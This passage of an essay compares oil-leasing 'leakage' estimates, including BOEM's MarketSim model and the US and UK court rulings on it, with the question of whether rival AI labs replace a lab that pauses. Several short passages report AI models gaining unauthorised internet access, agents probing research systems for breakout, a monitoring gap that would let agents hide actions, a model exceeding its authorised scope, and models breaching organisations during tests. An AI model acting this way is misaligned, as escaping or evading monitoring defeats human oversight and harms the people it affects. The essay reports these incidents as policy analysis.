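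OpenAI lost time, citing "great cost and delays to frontier research", but two weeks is short compared with the two to three and a half months that rivals have recently needed to match its best models. The company still expected others to reach the same point. At a briefing on the pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of the need "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

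Businesses showed little reaction. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts Anthropic's share at 43.8 percent in August, up 0.34 points, a smaller gain than in June or July. This is unsurprising, since OpenAI was still selling the same products.

The second pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that after a research model gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and it fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that training resumed with internet access blocked.

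Two rivals announced new models during those 11 days. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google. Both models must have been nearly ready when the pause began, because developers need far longer than 11 days to train and test a frontier model. The releases therefore don't show that rivals rushed to fill the gap. Any real response to the pause would appear in models released months later.

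OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The earlier GPT-6 Astra remained available, so customers could stay with OpenAI, as Fable 5's users could stay with Anthropic. Rivals could replace only the improvement between versions, which outsiders can't easily measure for a model they have never used.

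### When rivals held back too

Anthropic also slowed some work that summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it reported that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. If OpenAI's pause had caused Anthropic's, the replacement rate would be negative.

A simpler explanation is that both companies had similar problems at about the same time, so each might have paused whatever the other did. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Distinguishing imitation from a shared cause would require records of when and why Anthropic's managers decided to pause.

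Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, drew more direct replies. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give embedded outside evaluators access, and Musk posted "Dario is right", as ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed. In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implies that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary and cites Meta's delay of its Muse model as an example of caution.

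OpenAI matched the one step that slowed Anthropic only a little. Nobody offered to train fewer models in return. Altman's pledge therefore affects OpenAI's risk intensity but not how much it builds, although better oversight would apply to all its work.

Some of that oversight might have come about without Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, before Altman made his promise, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Crediting Anthropic with the change would require evidence that OpenAI gave evaluators more access than it had planned, or gave it sooner.

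In Zuckerberg's example, too, a delay for safety reasons counts as restraint only if the model would otherwise have been ready to sell. Companies also delay unfinished products for commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot tell from a public statement about safety which reason mattered more.

### Why short pauses are weak evidence

A developer that paused for two weeks kept its staff, its chips and nearly all its customers, whereas closing a lab would release all three. The 2026 pauses therefore can't show how many researchers would move to rivals after a closure, or how quickly cloud companies would rent out the chips.

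The pauses were also temporary, and rivals knew it. During the Iran war, shale companies drilled little because they expected the high oil price to fall. An AI lab similarly has little reason to sign a five-year chip contract to take advantage of a competitor's absence if that competitor will be back next month. It might sign one if the competitor announced that it was leaving for good.

Companies also choose when to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work after serious incidents, when governments and customers were likely to approve and rivals had their own reasons to be careful. If a lab held back when its competitors felt safe, they might be much more willing to speed up. The Fable 5 suspension avoids this problem because Anthropic didn't choose it, but suspending one company's model may also make its rivals more cautious. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later is an example.

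### How an event study could give a better answer

Economists use event studies to measure how news affects a company's share price. They forecast how the price would have moved without the news, usually from its past relationship with the rest of the market, then subtract the forecast from what happened. The same method could work for AI use or training. For each developer and each week:

unexpected change = actual output − forecast output

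The replacement rate up to a chosen date is then:

R = sum of rivals' unexpected changes / the lab's unexpected loss

In an invented example, a lab serves 60 units in a month when it would otherwise have served 100, and its rivals serve 322 when they would otherwise have served 300. The rivals replace 22 of the 40 missing units, or 55 percent. But the 300 is a forecast, and if it could be wrong by 5 percent in either direction, the rivals' true gain is between 7 and 37 units and the replacement rate is between about 18 and 93 percent. A 5 percent error would be hard to avoid, because total use on OpenRouter grew by a third in two weeks in June.

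Comparing affected with unaffected customers, as the studies of Europe's carbon market did with companies, would reduce the error. The Fable 5 order almost made this possible. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, American customers would have kept the model while foreign customers lost it. Researchers could then have compared the two groups' use of rival models, as long as both had followed similar trends before June.

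Task data could serve the same purpose. Programmers had more to lose from Fable 5's absence than translators did. If rivals' coding use jumped after 12 June while their translation use followed its old trend, the suspension would be a likely cause. GLM-5.2 would complicate this comparison because it was also a coding model. Researchers could exclude customers who tried GLM-5.2 in its first week, but this might remove the people who were looking for a replacement.

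A study also needs to date the pause. Rivals can respond only once they know about it, and they may learn of it before the public does. OpenAI told reporters in early August that it was pausing some work and gave details on 18 August, so a study that used the 18th as the start date might count early responses as part of the normal trend. Researchers could check their method by running the same calculation on ordinary weeks with no pause. If it often produces "replacement rates" of 50 percent in those weeks, a 50 percent result after a real pause is little evidence that rivals filled the gap.

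As with the Iran war, a single event gives no reliable margin of error, so researchers would have to combine many events. Frontier labs rarely close, but they often retire models, delay releases and have outages. Researchers could use outages of a few hours to measure how quickly customers can switch, and permanent retirements to see where customers settle. Neither would show whether rivals train a stronger model sooner.

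That question needs data that companies don't publish:

| Question | Data needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Did customers switch or stop using AI? | Each customer's daily use of every developer's models | Marketplaces and cloud companies, in part |
| Did rivals expand their research? | Planned and actual training runs, and chips rented | Labs and cloud companies |
| Did rivals release models sooner? | Release plans written before the pause | Labs |
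| Did researchers move? | Each team member's employer before and a year after | Labs, and partly public job profiles |
| Did rivals become less careful? | Time spent on safety tests before each release | Labs and their outside evaluators |

Release plans are the most valuable item because they come closest to recording what a rival would have done without the pause. If a rival planned in July to release a model in December but released it in October, after a competitor had stopped, the pause may explain the two-month difference. Release dates change for many reasons, so researchers would also need to know how far the rival usually missed its dates.

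Embedded evaluators could collect these plans. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give such evaluators access. Each month, an evaluator at each lab could store a dated copy of the lab's training and release schedule. After a pause, the evaluators could compare the schedules with what happened and publish only combined figures, so that no lab saw another's plans. They would have to start before the next pause, because a schedule reconstructed afterwards may reflect what the company wants to claim by then.

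## Who gains from a high replacement estimate

An oil company that opens a field producing 100 barrels a day adds 44 barrels a day to world output if the leakage rate is 56 percent, and none if it is 100 percent. The company sells the same oil in both cases, but a higher leakage estimate makes it seem to cause less climate damage. A producer asking for a permit or defending a lawsuit therefore gains from a high estimate.

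All producers can use this argument at once. If ten equal companies supply a market and any nine could fully replace the tenth, each can truthfully claim that closing would not reduce supply, even though closing all ten would end it.

Having a stake in an estimate doesn't make it wrong, but it is a good reason to check how the estimate was made. The clearest record of this comes from American offshore drilling, where one government agency both leases the seabed and estimates what would happen if it didn't.

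### How MarketSim works

The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), part of the US Department of the Interior, auctions the right to drill in federal waters. The National Environmental Policy Act requires it to compare the environmental effects of a sale with those of holding no sale. BOEM makes the comparison with a computer model called MarketSim.

The model starts from a forecast of energy supply, demand and prices, most of it from the government's Energy Information Administration (EIA). Each fuel has supply and demand elasticities, and American buyers also have cross-price elasticities, which show how much demand for one fuel changes when the price of another does. BOEM enters the expected offshore production, and the model finds the prices at which supply again equals demand. The output lists the energy sources that the offshore oil and gas would displace, which are also the sources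 that would replace it if BOEM held no sale.

Price (2021), in *Capabilities of MarketSim and the OECM for the Estimation of GHG Emissions*, reviewed MarketSim for BOEM as a consultant at Industrial Economics, the company that supports the model. MarketSim covers American energy in detail, with six other domestic sources of oil and nine ways of generating electricity. It covers oil worldwide, but for gas, coal and electricity it includes only the American market and its imports and exports. It also treats all crude oil as identical.

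The table shows the main results of a run described in BOEM's *Implications of Changes to MarketSim Baseline* (2025). The last row is the remainder.

| What would replace 100 units of offshore oil and gas | Units |
|---|---|
| Imported oil | 55.9 |
| American onshore oil | 12.1 |
| American onshore gas | 11.7 |
| Lower demand | 9.6 |
| Electricity from sources other than coal, oil and gas | 1.6 |
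| Other sources | 9.1 |

The replacement rate is lower than the roughly 90 percent this suggests, because people in other countries would have burned some of the imported oil if the price had not gone up. That oil replaces offshore oil in the United States without adding to world output.

### The buyers that BOEM left out

The United States uses about a fifth of the world's oil. If it produces 100 fewer barrels and the leakage rate is 56 percent, producers elsewhere pump 56 more barrels and buyers worldwide use 44 fewer. If all buyers cut their use by the same percentage, Americans use about 9 fewer barrels and foreign buyers use 35 fewer. The United States then needs 91 barrels from other sources, 56 of them newly pumped and 35 that foreign buyers would otherwise have used.

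An analyst who ignores the foreign buyers would conclude that other oil had replaced 91 barrels out of 100. If that oil is 10 percent dirtier, it emits as much as 100.1 of the original barrels, so not drilling seems to raise emissions slightly. Counting the foreign buyers lowers the replacement to 56 barrels, which emit as much as about 62 of the original ones, so not drilling cuts emissions by about 38 percent.

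For years, BOEM left the drop in foreign oil use out of its emissions estimates. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Friends of the Earth v. Haaland* (2022), a 2016 BOEM report found that emissions would be slightly higher if the agency held no lease sales for five years. In the same report, BOEM used MarketSim to estimate that foreign oil use would fall by about 1, 4 or 6 billion barrels without the sales, depending on the oil price. In the next sentence, BOEM explained that it had left this drop out of the emissions estimate because it didn't know which countries would use less oil, and countries use oil in different ways.

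The omission was large, since using a barrel of oil releases roughly 390 kilograms of carbon dioxide and 4 billion barrels would release about 1.6 billion tons. BOEM nevertheless repeated the finding in its environmental statements for later sales.

*Toward Rationality in Oil and Gas Leasing* (Rothschild and Sarinsky, 2021), a report from the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University, says that critical flaws in the model led BOEM and the Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land, to find that drilling had few or no net downstream emissions. It recommends fixing MarketSim or adapting the EIA's energy model.

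The most telling criticism is that the Interior Department treated replacement inconsistently. It assumed high replacement when it estimated the harm from drilling, but it counted the jobs and revenue from drilling without subtracting those displaced elsewhere. If other producers would replace 90 percent of a field's oil, they would also create many of the jobs.

### What American judges objected to

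American courts reviewing these analyses decide whether the agency examined how much oil others would supply and gave reasons that fit its own evidence. They don't estimate the amount themselves.

*WildEarth Guardians v. BLM* (2017) concerned coal leases in Wyoming. The Bureau of Land Management had assumed that other coal would fully replace any it refused to lease, so refusing would not change emissions. The Tenth Circuit appeals court rejected this assumption because the agency had no evidence for it and because it "ignores basic supply and demand principles", as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quotes the ruling. Removing so much coal from the market would raise its price, and power companies would burn less. The judges also rejected the defence that the assumption was a small part of a long analysis, since the agency itself had treated emissions as critical to the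 decision. They left the leases in place while the agency redid the analysis.

*Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2020) was a challenge to Liberty, an Alaskan drilling project. BOEM had used MarketSim and assumed that foreign oil use would be the same with or without the project. The Ninth Circuit appeals court held that the agency had to estimate the foreign emissions or explain more specifically why it couldn't. It also gave BOEM's forecast less deference than usual, because the agency's expertise was in managing offshore energy, not in the economics of greenhouse gases.

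BOEM responded in January 2021 with a longer explanation, claiming that the detailed foreign data "would not be obtainable at any cost" for a near-term analysis. But for years its critics had been sending it papers from the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), one of which multiplied BOEM's own barrel estimates by standard figures for the carbon in oil. A few weeks after approving a huge sale in the Gulf of Mexico in 2021, BOEM published a draft for its next sale that used much the same method. BOEM acknowledged in the draft that it had acquired no new data or capabilities since the Liberty ruling.

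Friends of the Earth and other groups sued over the Gulf sale. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that BOEM had significant experience with energy markets and deserved substantial deference, but still ruled against it. Counting the foreign buyers would hardly have been more speculative than the estimate BOEM had published without them. The judge held only that BOEM could have produced a reliable estimate with what it already had, not that SEI's method was the best.

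The ruling had little practical effect on the leases. The court cancelled the sale, but within months Congress reinstated it and ordered three more.

### Later revisions and rulings

By 2023 BOEM was counting foreign emissions. *Healthy Gulf v. Haaland*, a 2025 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, gives the agency's estimate for another Gulf sale. BOEM put the climate damage at $3.9 billion. About three quarters of that, $2.91 billion, came from higher emissions abroad, which earlier analyses had left out.

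The judge faulted this analysis for its baseline. MarketSim relied on a 2020 EIA forecast that predated the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that subsidised clean energy. BOEM answered that the EIA had not yet updated its forecast and that Congress had set a deadline for the sale. The judge accepted this as a reason for not putting newer data into MarketSim, but not as a reason for making no forecast at all, since BOEM itself had written that new climate policies could cause major changes in energy markets.

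BOEM's 2025 paper, written by the model's consultants, suggests that the baseline matters little, because raising or lowering all supply and demand by 10 percent hardly changed the list of replacements. That is a weak test, since the size of the market cancels out in the basic leakage formula. A baseline with much more electrification was a better test, and it raised the share replaced by lower demand from 9.6 to 12.5 percent. The consultants gave this result less weight because it didn't match recent federal policy. SEI's estimates for ending new federal leases varied far more because they also allowed for changes in climate policy at home and abroad.

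BOEM (2026) describes the latest update, which replaced the baseline with the EIA's 2026 forecast. That forecast doesn't include foreign oil production, so the consultants used growth rates from OPEC for years after 2027. OPEC, a group of oil-exporting governments, has an interest in how much oil the world expects to need. Its figures affect the size of the market but not the elasticities, so any bias should have little effect on the replacement rate. The EIA also renamed its main forecast the "Counterfactual Baseline" because people kept mistaking it for a prediction of the most likely future.

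Estimates now have less influence on whether sales happen, because Congress has ordered at least 30 more Gulf sales by 2040, as Childs (2025) notes in *Healthy Gulf v. DOI*. Her opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Interior's leasing programme for 2024 to 2029. The case concerned coastal communities, an endangered whale and other uses of the sea, not how much oil others would supply. But the judges allowed Interior to describe some harms in words because there was no settled method for quantifying them. In May 2025 the US Supreme Court had also told judges, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, to defer more to agencies' environmental reviews. American agencies may therefore face fewer defeats like the one in 2022, although the reasoning that courts faulted is still mistaken.

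### Burning the oil from Horse Hill

*Finch v. Surrey County Council* (2024) concerned what emissions a producer must report before anyone considers replacement. The council had approved oil production at Horse Hill, in southern England, after assessing the emissions from the site but not those from burning the oil. Sarah Finch, a local campaigner, challenged the decision, and the UK Supreme Court ruled for her by three votes to two. Both sides agreed that somebody would certainly burn the oil, so the majority held that the emissions from burning it were an effect of the project.

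Lord Leggatt, who wrote the majority judgment, also doubted that leaving oil in the ground in one place leads to an equal increase in production elsewhere. He cited an estimate in a United Nations report that each barrel left undeveloped cuts world use by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels, a leakage rate of 40 to 80 percent. But the ruling didn't depend on that range. A council has to state the full emissions first, and can then consider how much of them would have happened anyway. If it starts with the net figure, readers can't see how much the replacement assumption lowered it.

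### How leakage warnings earned free permits

In Europe, industries argued that a carbon price would drive production abroad, and they won free emission permits. The rules adopted in 2009 protected any industry whose trade with countries outside the EU exceeded 30 percent of its sales and imports combined, even if the carbon price cost it almost nothing. Industries could also qualify because of high carbon costs, or a combination of trade and carbon costs. From 2013, protected industries received free permits for all their emissions up to a benchmark set by the cleanest plants. Others received 80 percent of that amount, falling to 30 percent by 2020.

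A company that warned of leakage kept its permits whether or not it would have moved. For *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk*, Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2014) interviewed managers about how likely their companies were to relocate, and concluded that the rules paid companies far more than the risk justified. Distributing the same number of permits differently could have cut expected job losses by more than half.

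The leakage warnings were also hard to disprove. Researchers later measured little leakage in these industries, but companies could reply that the free permits had prevented it. If leakage had been high, they could have asked for more permits. Similarly, if an AI lab never holds back because it expects rivals to replace it, nobody can see whether they would have.

### What the industry gets right

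Other producers do replace some of the oil, and BOEM's errors don't mean the true figure is low. Fell and colleagues, who argue for closing fields, still estimate that other producers replace more than half the oil. A new lease may take years to produce anything, and leakage tends to grow as competitors have more time to expand. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found some merit in the oil industry's argument that emissions are hard to predict when the government has only just offered a lease.

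Correcting one omission can also introduce a bias in the other direction. Price points out that MarketSim does not model foreign buyers switching from oil to coal or gas. Counting the oil they give up but not the coal or gas they burn instead overstates the benefit of not drilling. The Norwegian study avoided this bias by counting the switch.

Opponents of drilling also have an interest in the estimate. Rothschild and Sarinsky wrote that better analysis would support "ambitious" reforms to the leasing programme. They already favoured such reforms, which is partly why they recommended the method. Investors who sell carbon credits from closed wells earn more if the leakage estimate is low. In AI, a campaign for a single company to stop is more persuasive if people think rivals wouldn't fill the gap.

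Producers sometimes prefer a low estimate too. An AI lab that pauses training will want credit for reducing risk, and a lab raising money will want investors to believe its models are hard to match. A company that gives different estimates to different audiences hasn't really estimated how much of its work others would replace.

### When an AI lab estimates its own replacement

AI developers that cite their rivals as a reason to continue also hold most of the evidence on whether those rivals would fill the gap. Outsiders can compare public models and see some customer data, but release plans and unreleased models are mostly private.

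Anthropic now has a rule that depends on such an estimate. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous, and earlier versions included a pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that version 3.0 dropped this pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argues in the policy that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on without strong protections. This argument combines a high replacement rate with a claim that the replacements would be riskier.

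The condition makes some sense for dangers that begin when a capability first appears. A lab that is six months ahead can delay such a danger by up to six months if it pauses. If it is level with a rival, the rival develops the capability on schedule and the pause achieves much less. A conditional promise may also be more honest than an absolute one that the company would abandon under pressure.

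But the condition is least likely to require a pause when the race is close, which is when some economic models predict that companies compete hardest. If every lab adopted it and none had a significant lead, the policy wouldn't oblige any of them to stop. This could easily be the usual situation, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models were almost level in June 2026. A lab with a stronger unreleased model may have a larger lead than its public models suggest, but only that lab would know.

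A lab that doesn't want to pause also gains from judging its lead to be small, just as an oil company gains from judging itself easy to replace. That doesn't mean Anthropic would understate its lead, and it partially paused training in the summer of 2026 without waiting for a clear one. But outsiders can't check a company's judgement about its lead unless it publishes how it measures that lead and how large a lead it needs to pause.

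### Testing a claim that others would build it

The court cases suggest what an AI developer should provide. "Others will build it anyway" is the same kind of claim as the coal agency's claim of perfect substitution, and it gives no number or date that anyone can check. A testable version would name a capability and a deadline. With invented numbers, a lab might write that if it cancelled its next model, there would be an 80 percent chance that another developer would release one with the same score on a named benchmark within six months. The lab should also describe the harm its model could do before allowing for replacement, as the judges in *Finch* required for oil. Otherwise, a dangerous model and a harmless one would look alike whenever the lab expected full replacement.

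The estimate should be a range, such as 50 to 90 percent, and the lab should explain what would put the truth at either end. BOEM had a range of 1 to 6 billion barrels and treated it as zero because the details were uncertain. An AI lab would make the same mistake if it ignored the time its rivals save by copying its work because that time is hard to measure. A range also makes the decision easier to judge. A lab half as risky as its rivals has a threshold of 50 percent, so a range of 60 to 90 percent would support staying, while a range of 30 to 90 percent would leave the question open.

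People outside the company should make an estimate too. BOEM's critics could find its omission because the agency had published the number of missing barrels, and SEI could then calculate the emissions with public data. An AI lab could likewise publish its method and give its private inputs to evaluators who work with several labs. The Ninth Circuit's point about expertise also applies here, because a lab's knowledge of its own models doesn't make it an expert on how its competitors would react.

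Developers and critics should both disclose what they stand to gain. For a lab, this includes revenue from the model, its investors' stakes and any payments from rivals, such as rent for chips. A lab should also use the same replacement estimate everywhere. If it tells regulators that a rival would match its model within three months, it should tell investors the same or explain the difference. Interior's analysts had no rule requiring this, so they could count replacement when estimating emissions and ignore it when estimating jobs.

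Somebody then has to compare the forecast with what happens. If a lab releases its model, nobody can observe what rivals would have done without it, but part of the claim is still testable. Suppose the lab predicted that a rival would match the model within three months, and the nearest one takes nine. The rivals had the released model to study and imitate, so without it they would probably have taken at least as long. The lab therefore probably overestimated how replaceable it was, unless rivals could have made up the difference with the chips and staff it would have freed by stopping.

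The test works less well in the other direction. A rival that catches up in two months may have done so by copying, and might have taken a year on its own. An evaluator could reduce this uncertainty by comparing the rival's plans from before the release with what it did afterwards. Over several releases, these comparisons would show whether a lab's forecasts were usually too high, and regulators could then adjust its next forecast.
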